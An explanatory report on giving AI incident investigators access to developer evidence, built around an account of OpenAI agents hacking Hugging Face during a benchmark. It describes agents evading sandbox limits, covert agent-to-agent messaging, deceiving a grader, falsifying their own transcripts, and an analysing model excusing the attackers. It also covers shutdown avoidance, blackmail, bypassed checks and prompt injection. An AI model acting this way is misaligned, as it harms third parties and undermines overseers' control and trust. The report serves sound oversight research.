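# Access to AI system internals for incident investigators: tiers, escrow and secure testing

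## What does an AI incident investigator need to see, and why is it withheld?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system's behaviour causes harm, nearly causes harm, or clearly breaks limits that its developer or user had set. The developer holds most of the evidence investigators need to work out what happened and why: records of what the system did, the model itself, the history of its training and the memories of the staff who built it. Ordinary users can see almost none of these "system internals". A developer that gave all of them to every investigator who asked would put its secrets and its users' privacy at risk, but if it gave nothing, outsiders would have to rely on its account of the cause. The practical problem is to find the smallest disclosure that lets an outsider tell the plausible causes apart, and a safe way to make it.

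The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident narrowly, as an event that leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definition of an incident. A wider definition that includes near misses is more useful for finding causes, since a near miss and a disaster can have the same cause, and aviation has long collected reports of both.

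Many of the incidents that now worry governments involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Working backwards from one event

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", describes a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. The deletion looks the same to an investigator whether the model blundered while trying to make the system faster or meant to escape oversight. If it was a blunder, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

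The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a milder explanation. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. The researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the prompt made the priority clear, the behaviour disappeared. Because the ten cases were picked to make a point, they can't be used to estimate what share of incidents are innocent, but they show that an investigator can conclude little from the act alone.

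In an audit before release, by contrast, the auditor has a model and tries to find out what it might do. Until recently, such audits often covered only the final checkpoint, the copy of the model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless.

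A security response has another aim, to stop the damage, and its methods can hinder an investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and the outsiders it had invited to study the incident could not run that model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

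In a lawsuit, a court decides who must pay or stop doing something. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants an order that keeps OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computers. A judge could grant or refuse that order without learning what in the agents' training led to the break-in.

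### What the developer holds

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are choices in training and design. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures in handling these, such as overlooking a warning or misreading a request. They use "cognitive" to describe observable mistakes, without assuming a human-like mind.

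Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft's assistant 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Anyone could learn this from the public advisories, but nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether the model had failed to identify the instructions as coming from a stranger, or had identified them correctly and followed them anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the activity logs, the model's written reasoning, and the documents and change logs for Copilot's defences and the later patch.

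The table lists the main kinds of evidence, what an investigator might learn from each, and what the developer could lose if it leaked.

| Evidence | What it can reveal about a cause | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model) and checkpoints (copies saved at particular moments) | Whether the model does the same thing again, and when in training the tendency appeared | Whoever copies the weights can run the model, without the developer's safeguards |
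| Transcripts: the full record of a run, with instructions, tool calls, results, outputs and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) | The order of events, what the model had just read, and any stated plan to break a rule | Users' private data, and raw reasoning from which competitors could learn |
| Scaffold: the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions | Faults outside the model, such as a filter that missed a malicious email | Engineering methods, and a map of weak points for attackers |
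| System instructions: the standing text that the developer puts before every conversation | Whether the developer had, in effect, asked for the behaviour | Often little |
| Training data and training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Some of the developer's most valuable methods, and personal or copyrighted material |
| Monitoring records: alerts, and what staff did about them | When the developer could have noticed, and whether anyone acted | Hints on how to evade the monitors, and evidence of carelessness |
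| Internal messages | What staff knew, feared and decided | Liability, embarrassment and unrelated business plans |
| Staff knowledge | How to read the other records, and changes that nobody wrote down | Methods, and damaging testimony |

How much an investigator needs to see depends on the incident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The cause was a change to its system instructions, so a few lines of text were enough to explain it. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made the model GPT-4o flatter its users. Even with all the training records, OpenAI offered only a hypothesis, that several changes to training had done harm in combination although each had looked beneficial. An outsider would have needed the same records, because transcripts could not have established this.

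Transcripts are the natural place to start, but the chain of thought does not always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues also cite an experiment at OpenAI, in which Baker and co-workers found that penalising models for writing about cheating could teach them to hide it. An investigator therefore wants to rerun the model and change one thing at a time, to measure effects that would be hard to measure by reading alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. When they removed a single instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

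Such reruns are possible only if someone saves the necessary records in time. According to the same essay, they require at least the transcript and snapshots of the files the agent was working on, and even these may not be enough if the agent dealt with live outside services. Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage almost entirely.

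### Four interests in secrecy

NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (March 2024) gives a shorter list of what outside evaluators need: documentation, data, code and models. It adds that they may also need information about how a company makes decisions. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, made access to components "subject to intellectual property, privacy, and security protections". Those are three of the four interests developers have in withholding evidence.

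Security matters most for the weights, because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy and the thief can remove its safeguards. Each outside body that holds a copy is one more place to steal it from, and evaluators do attract attackers. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed that someone had stolen one of its access keys in March, though it believes the thief reached nothing sensitive.

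Developers also worry about helping competitors, who would gain less from the account of an incident than from the details around it, such as how a developer built its training tasks. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it cut some context about the main model's training from the report by Wijk and colleagues. This concern is legitimate but easy to exaggerate, because readers cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped a rival or embarrassed the company.

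Unlike the other two concerns, privacy belongs to the users. A person who pasted medical records into a conversation never agreed to show them to an investigator, and the developer cannot simply agree on that person's behalf. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs, and that fuller logs be available to investigators who can show they need them.

Legal exposure also gives companies a reason to withhold information. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley argued for developer liability on the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", in Liu's account. A company that expects to pay has a motive to write little down and share less, and Ezell and colleagues list unclear liability as one thing that discourages full reporting. But NTIA was right to leave this interest off its list of protections. Stolen weights, copied methods and exposed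 conversations do damage whether they reach the public or only the other side in a lawsuit, so they justify safeguards against both. Fear of what claimants could prove with accurate evidence may explain why a company resists litigants, but it is no independent reason to keep the facts from the public.

### Who investigates, and how they get evidence

The developer is nearly always the first investigator and has the best access to evidence, since it has every log and can question its own staff. But it also has what Ezell and colleagues call "poor incentives" to share some of what it finds, and nobody outside checks its methods. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's 37-page account of the attack alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. The outside analysis was longer but narrower in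 scope, so readers had to rely on OpenAI for what happened before and after the main events.

Invited non-profits get what they can negotiate. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Terms have varied since, even for reviews of the same document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later and drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic. Anthropic again had a contractual right to redact the published text, but this time METR could disclose that Anthropic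 had used it and whether the findings depended on what was missing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 16 October, a few days before the first of these two reviews appeared, that the company was giving METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on their review before that announcement and did not have such access. No incident prompted these risk reviews, but an invited incident investigator has to negotiate the same terms.

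Government institutes have also relied on companies' cooperation. The British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's model o1 before its release, and Ezell and colleagues see such joint programmes as a possible model for incident work. A statutory body is in a stronger position because it can legally demand evidence. European Union law requires serious AI incidents to be reported, while the United States has no equivalent federal statute, as The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* points out. American legislators have had to ask companies for information. In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI written questions, including whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to the Senate hearing later that month.

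A court's expert sees what a judge orders the parties to produce, usually under an order that forbids sharing it. That power is considerable, but it is available only after somebody brings a claim, and by then the ordinary logs may be gone.

### Tiers, escrow and secure testing

An access tier is a level of access with rules on who gets it, where, for how long and what triggers it. Ezell and colleagues outline a rough set of tiers. Every incident report would include the exact model version and redacted logs, investigators could request fuller records, and a severe incident could justify access to the model's internals. The trigger is hard to set because someone has to decide how serious an incident is before anyone knows its cause, and an incident that looks minor may need the deepest access.

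In escrow, a neutral party holds material and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. Businesses have long used it for software. The supplier deposits its source code, and if the supplier goes bankrupt, the customer receives the code and can keep the product running. For AI incidents, escrow would preserve evidence that a developer might otherwise delete on schedule. Because the release conditions would be set in advance, the developer could not decide after an incident whether to cooperate.

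Secure testing lets investigators use material that they cannot copy. The simplest form is a secure room, where they may inspect evidence under supervision but take none of it away. A more technical form is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Investigators could send test questions to a model inside an enclave and leave with the answers but not the weights. Secure testing protects weights far better than training methods, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers, but an engineer who reads how a company trains its models will remember it.

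## What did outsiders get to see after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see everything the models could do. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

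ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way, and agents given these tasks began to look for another way. They could all reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its agents. On 8 July one agent discovered that it could create folders there and use the folder names as messages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also concluded from reading the ExploitGym paper that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag by cheating, so much of what they did next was an attempt to deceive that grader.

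On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and began running their own commands there. About 700 agents took part. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI counted 41 server processes on which they had run code and four private code repositories that they had downloaded. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, and made the attack public the next day. The agents had been trying to fool a grader that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have had full marks on the first day.

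### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI and METR reached an agreement on 29 July. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They had expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models on the evidence. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

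The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for everything else, and OpenAI chose what to supply. It eventually supplied two large collections. The first was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that the agents had split up to fit into folder names. After sorting these out, the investigators had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The second collection was about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

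The agreement let the investigators ask seven questions: which models took part and what OpenAI used them for, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The agreement did not cover three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also ruled out examining OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

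Published accounts disagree about the period investigators were asked to examine. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, and Wijk and colleagues gave the same week in a summary of their findings. Their full report gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator control of Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The shorter period is nearly right in practice, because almost every transcript the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. They saw just one from before OpenAI wiped the earlier message board on 6 July.

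OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, which paraphrases many of the others. It also cut some figures, such as how often the agents' virtual computers had reset. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

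### The transcripts came late

The investigators did not have the evidence they needed until their third visit, and the conclusions they could draw changed substantially over the three visits.

| Visit | Evidence in hand | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 285; the full message board only late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
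| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts and the full message board | The transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first | Who had written nearly every message, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI handed over every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned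 the board's address. The investigators drew another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and believed they had identified the agents that wrote six more.

The fuller set also let the investigators correct mistakes. "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent out hundreds of assignments and was among the main organisers of the cheating. Until the third visit, the investigators had taken it for a stage in some project.

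They also learned only on that visit that agents had tampered with their own records, so a report written after the planned two days would have missed this. An agent would appear to run one command while a hidden process substituted a different output. In one trial, a command that should have printed REAL returned SPOOFTEST. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, though a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot.

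OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, seems to contradict Wijk and colleagues. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their records, but says no attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the matter, because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their remit.

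The cut-off date made even evidence from inside the permitted period harder to verify. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator control over the machines that ran it and could probably have edited or deleted old messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had done so to any important extent, but could not check because they had no transcripts from 19 July, which fell outside the scope.

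### What they could not find out

The investigators could not rerun the main model's agents because the model was locked away. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The security reason was obvious, since agents running on the model had just broken into two companies' systems. But the restriction left the investigators unable to test whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if the instructions had offered a way to report a broken task, or had told them to stay off other people's computers.

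OpenAI did run an experiment of this kind, testing how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the model could be more than a hundred times less likely to do so when run with the public ChatGPT's software and system instructions. If that holds for the research model, much of the problem came from the evaluation's bare set-up and is easy to fix. But OpenAI did not name the model it tested, and it had stopped running the research model by 25 July, so the result may well describe a different one. The research model's weights are still in restricted storage, so it could be tested properly later.

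Training was the other large gap in what outsiders saw, though OpenAI's technical report describes it in some detail. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that cheating, probing of infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had all increased during a run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that the research model had trained during the weeks when an earlier message board was in use, so it may have learned to use such boards then.

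This explanation is plausible, and a company trying only to protect itself would probably have published less. Still, nobody from METR or Redwood examined the training records behind it. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took orders from strangers on a message board, but the investigators could not follow this up. Anyone who wants to know whether OpenAI's next model will behave the same way therefore has to rely on OpenAI's reading of its own records.

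The investigators also had no mandate to ask what OpenAI's staff had known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signals. A team inside OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory; OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the evaluations two days later. The alert and the decision to restart both fell within the period the investigators covered, but the seven questions concerned the agents and the benchmark, so only OpenAI has explained why its staff acted as they did.

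At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the agents, but they never identified it.

### An OpenAI model read the evidence

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about one in twenty of the attacking agents. OpenAI removed the filters that had at first stopped Sol from handling material about hacking, and raised its usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

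The investigators described a type of behaviour, such as an agent deceiving humans or helping other agents to its own detriment. Sol then went through every transcript, picked out relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Further copies of Sol read the highest-rated examples and a random selection, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could.

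The investigators caught a number of errors by Sol. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had labelled the change "isolated diagnostics". Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it replied that the first copy might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent had obtained approval from the message board, that is, from the other attackers.

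Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either copy meant to mislead them. But they add that they might not have noticed if Sol had lied, and that reading about so much collusion between agents could have made it more inclined to collude. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also drew attention to the paradox of relying on AI to investigate AI.

How much this matters depends on the finding. The figure of about 1,200 agents closely matches the number of transcripts found by a plain text search, which involves no judgement. The estimate that 700 joined the attack needed Sol's judgement, but participation in a hacking campaign is fairly easy to recognise. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, deserves the most caution. It rests on sweeps by Sol, and if Sol made excuses for the agents, it would undercount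 such attempts. The first sweep for deception also missed the falsified transcripts.

A different model would have helped. Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models, according to OpenAI's first statement about the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send raw transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines. Even a weaker model would give a useful second opinion on a sample. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether they had this option. They think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, but that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

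### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, described it that way. Critics replied that nobody in most industries would use the word. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed the questions, selected the evidence and supplied the model that analysed it, and it had the right to cut the result. It could also decline to invite METR next time. Some critics added that three people were far too few for an incident of this size, and that the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure deserved an outside investigation just as much as the attack on Hugging Face.

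The critics are right about the terms of access. The investigators could freely analyse what they received, but they could not decide what to investigate. There is less evidence that OpenAI used its control to distort the findings. It twice extended the access, each time just after the investigators sent it a draft admitting that they might be missing important evidence. They had offered to publish with that admission in place, and OpenAI at first preferred this to assembling a complete dataset, but it changed its mind after the second draft. The prospect of a published report with a large gap in its evidence seems to have given the investigators some leverage. The investigators also described the limits at length, which is how the critics learned about most of them.

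The report's contents are the best reply. The public already knew about the message board, because OpenAI had described it at a security conference on 5 August. But in its July statement OpenAI had portrayed the models as intent on stealing test solutions, and an article in Fortune (2026) later that month suggested that the models might not have regarded this as cheating. The transcripts suggest a different motive. Wijk and colleagues had Sol examine 100 agents that joined at the height of the rush. Sol labelled about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. Still, the agents had little need for stolen answers, because they had known for days how to calculate their flags, as OpenAI acknowledges in its own post.

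Many agents also recognised that they were exceeding their task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Sol found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Other agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others.

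OpenAI's technical report has much less of this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) says that OpenAI left most of the important questions unanswered, and expresses astonishment at what the outsiders added. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* criticizes the technical report for including almost no verbatim reasoning from the models. That is true, although OpenAI's shorter post quotes a fair amount.

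The most telling evidence for the critics is a footnote by the investigators. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware while working that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions but do not list those judgement calls.

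## What is the least that must be disclosed to find the cause?

On 28 July 2026, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out what it thinks an investigation needs. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, as opposed to the ability to do so. METR asked for a great deal, but investigators can explain many incidents with much less. They usually need the transcript around the harmful action, including everything the model had just read, and the parts of the scaffold that handled the action. They also need to rerun the model, changing one thing at a time. They need evidence about training only if the reruns point to a tendency that the model brought to the task, and they hardly ever need their own copy of the weights.

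### What METR asked for

METR's questions about an agent's conduct resemble those in its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and what the root cause was. It wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with it.

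To answer all this, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would have complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in, and could interview staff. They could also run classifiers over the training data. A classifier here is a model that is given a written question, such as "did the agent break out of its sandbox?", and marks the records that match. Investigators could then learn how often something had happened in training without reading the records. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which the developer retrains a model without part of the data and compares the results.

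Some of these questions require far more access than others. Investigators can learn which safeguards were on from staff and configuration files. But somebody has to run the model to find out whether an agent would have gone further in a situation that never arose, because no record can show that. Questions about training involve the records that developers guard most closely.

METR would reserve deep investigations for the most serious incidents. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, and METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner and show whether the more sensitive evidence is worth requesting.

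### Starting from the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues start from their three groups of causes (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors) and ask what evidence would show which of them contributed. Investigators would use activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools.

Their split between routine reports and fuller records on request does a lot to limit disclosure. Nobody knows on the day of an incident which records will matter, but a company can keep many records without showing them to anyone. They ask this of both developers and deployers, the companies that use a model in a product.

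Under their framework, an incident can have several causes. A cognitive error is closest to the harm, but it arises from the system and its context. If a malicious web page makes an agent leak private data, the page is one cause and weak filtering of the agent's inputs is another. The website's owner could remove the page and the developer could improve the filter, so an investigator who stopped at the first cause would miss one of these remedies.

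In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. They would add three things to Ezell and colleagues' list. Records of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory (the notes it keeps between sessions) could reveal tampering. A record of which agent or person delegated each piece of work could help locate the original breach. Where several agents worked together, investigators would also need their messages and a description of how they were connected.

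Memory makes it harder to limit the period that investigators examine, because an attacker can plant a false note long before it does harm. European Union law requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise built up in small steps may go unnoticed for longer. They also report that experts worry that incident reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system. Every item added to a standard report increases both risks.

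*FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for AI forensics, matches questions about a system to the material that might answer them. For questions about a model's intended purpose and capabilities, for example, it lists the final model, training checkpoints, training tools and the model's code. Such a list helps a developer decide what to keep, but it is less useful for deciding what an investigator can do without.

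### A test for what to leave out

None of these works gives a rule for leaving things out, and the following test is not taken from them. An item belongs in the minimum disclosure set if an investigator cannot tell two plausible causes apart without it. If a less sensitive item also separates them, the investigator should use that one instead. If both causes call for the same repair, finding out which one was responsible may not justify exposing secrets.

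To illustrate the test, suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails new bank details, and the agent changes the supplier's record and sends £40,000 to the new account. The manufacturer requires an employee to telephone the supplier before anyone changes an account number, but nobody telephoned.

Four explanations fit these facts. The email may have contained an injected instruction, text invisible to people that told the agent the change was already approved. There may have been a scaffold fault, in which the software that checks whether anyone has made the call wrongly returned "confirmed". The agent may have misread an employee's request to "update the supplier's details and pay", which referred to the postal address, as approval of the new bank account. Or the model may have learned in training a tendency to complete a task even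 when a check stands in the way.

The bank's records are the same in all four cases, and the agent's report that it has paid the invoice doesn't help tell them apart either. The table lists what would distinguish the two causes in each of the six possible pairs.

| Causes to tell apart | What separates them | Smallest form that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction or scaffold fault | The email exactly as the model received it, and the result of the confirmation check | One email with its hidden text, and one line of the tool log |
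| Injected instruction or misread request | Reruns without the hidden text, and reruns with a clearer request | How often the agent pays in each version |
| Injected instruction or learned tendency | Reruns without the hidden text | How often the agent still pays |
| Scaffold fault or misread request | The result of the confirmation check, and reruns with a clearer request | One line of the tool log, and how often the agent pays |
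| Scaffold fault or learned tendency | Reruns in which the check correctly returns "not confirmed" | How often the agent still pays |
| Misread request or learned tendency | Reruns with a clearer request, and the model's answer when someone asks what the employee approved | How often the agent pays, the answers, and the reasoning just before the payment |

A few items provide nearly all the evidence needed to find the cause. The manufacturer already has the email, the employee's request and the tool log, and it can black out anything about its other suppliers. If the confirmation check returned the wrong answer, whoever built the scaffold has to show only the few lines of code behind that check. The model's developer supplies the exact model version, the system instructions, the raw reasoning around the payment, and a way to rerun the model.

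The reruns are essential because a possible cause found in the transcript may have had no effect. Suppose the email did contain hidden text, and the agent pays in 46 of 50 reruns with the text and 45 of 50 without it. The fraudster tried to inject an instruction, but the agent would have paid anyway. If payments fall to 3 in 50 when the employee asks only for a change of postal address, the agent had misread the request. If they stay above 40, and the confirmation check is working, a learned tendency is the best remaining explanation.

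Causes can also combine. The hidden text might work only when the request is vague. The investigator can test this by running the agent with and without the hidden text, on both the vague and the clear request. At 50 runs for each of the four combinations, that makes 200 runs. If the agent pays only when it has both the hidden text and the vague request, removing either would have prevented the loss.

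Investigators need to look at training only at this point, and a count of relevant training records may be enough. The investigator writes a question for a classifier, such as "did the agent get past a confirmation step without confirmation, and did it receive a reward?", and the developer runs the classifier over the training records without having to hand them over. The investigator then reads a small random sample under supervision to check that the classifier works.

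An agent may act differently each time it meets the same situation, so reruns can show how often it tends to do something, but not exactly what happened in the incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites a study of an autonomous agent that identified this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing events. If the agent made this payment only once in a thousand tries, an investigator would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The minimum disclosure therefore has to include enough runs as well as the right documents.

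### How reruns have changed conclusions

The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a real experiment with a payment much like the invented one. A model has to repay a friend, and a second address differs from the friend's by one letter. In one version, the model has been told to send money to the wrong address. In the other, a model does the honest task, and the researchers then change the spelling throughout its record so it appears to have made the same payment innocently. A good forensic method should incriminate only the first model. The researchers call the set-up "hacky" and do not report a result, but it is a fair test of whether a method can find more than the payment itself.

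They did complete an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They gave the model a small programming job that ended with saving its changes to a shared library. An automatic check blocked the save because the library already contained many unrelated errors. In 13% of runs the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, and its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

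The researchers tested the obvious explanation, that the model was lazy. As they reduced the number of errors, the model bypassed the check less often, as laziness would predict. They also asked it what someone else in this position should do. It never answered that the errors should stay, so it had not simply misunderstood the job. Finally, they let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model hiding its misconduct should choose a narrow review more often after cheating, and this one did not. They concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they acknowledged that the last test could have missed it.

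Reading the reasoning would also have suggested laziness, so here the reruns mainly ruled out worse explanations. In other cases, reading the reasoning misleads. The same essay cites work by Macar and colleagues on models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they blackmailed someone, though a person reading the transcripts would probably have blamed those sentences.

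The most detailed public replays of a real incident come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. AISI (2026) found no resulting real-world harm but treated the incident as serious.

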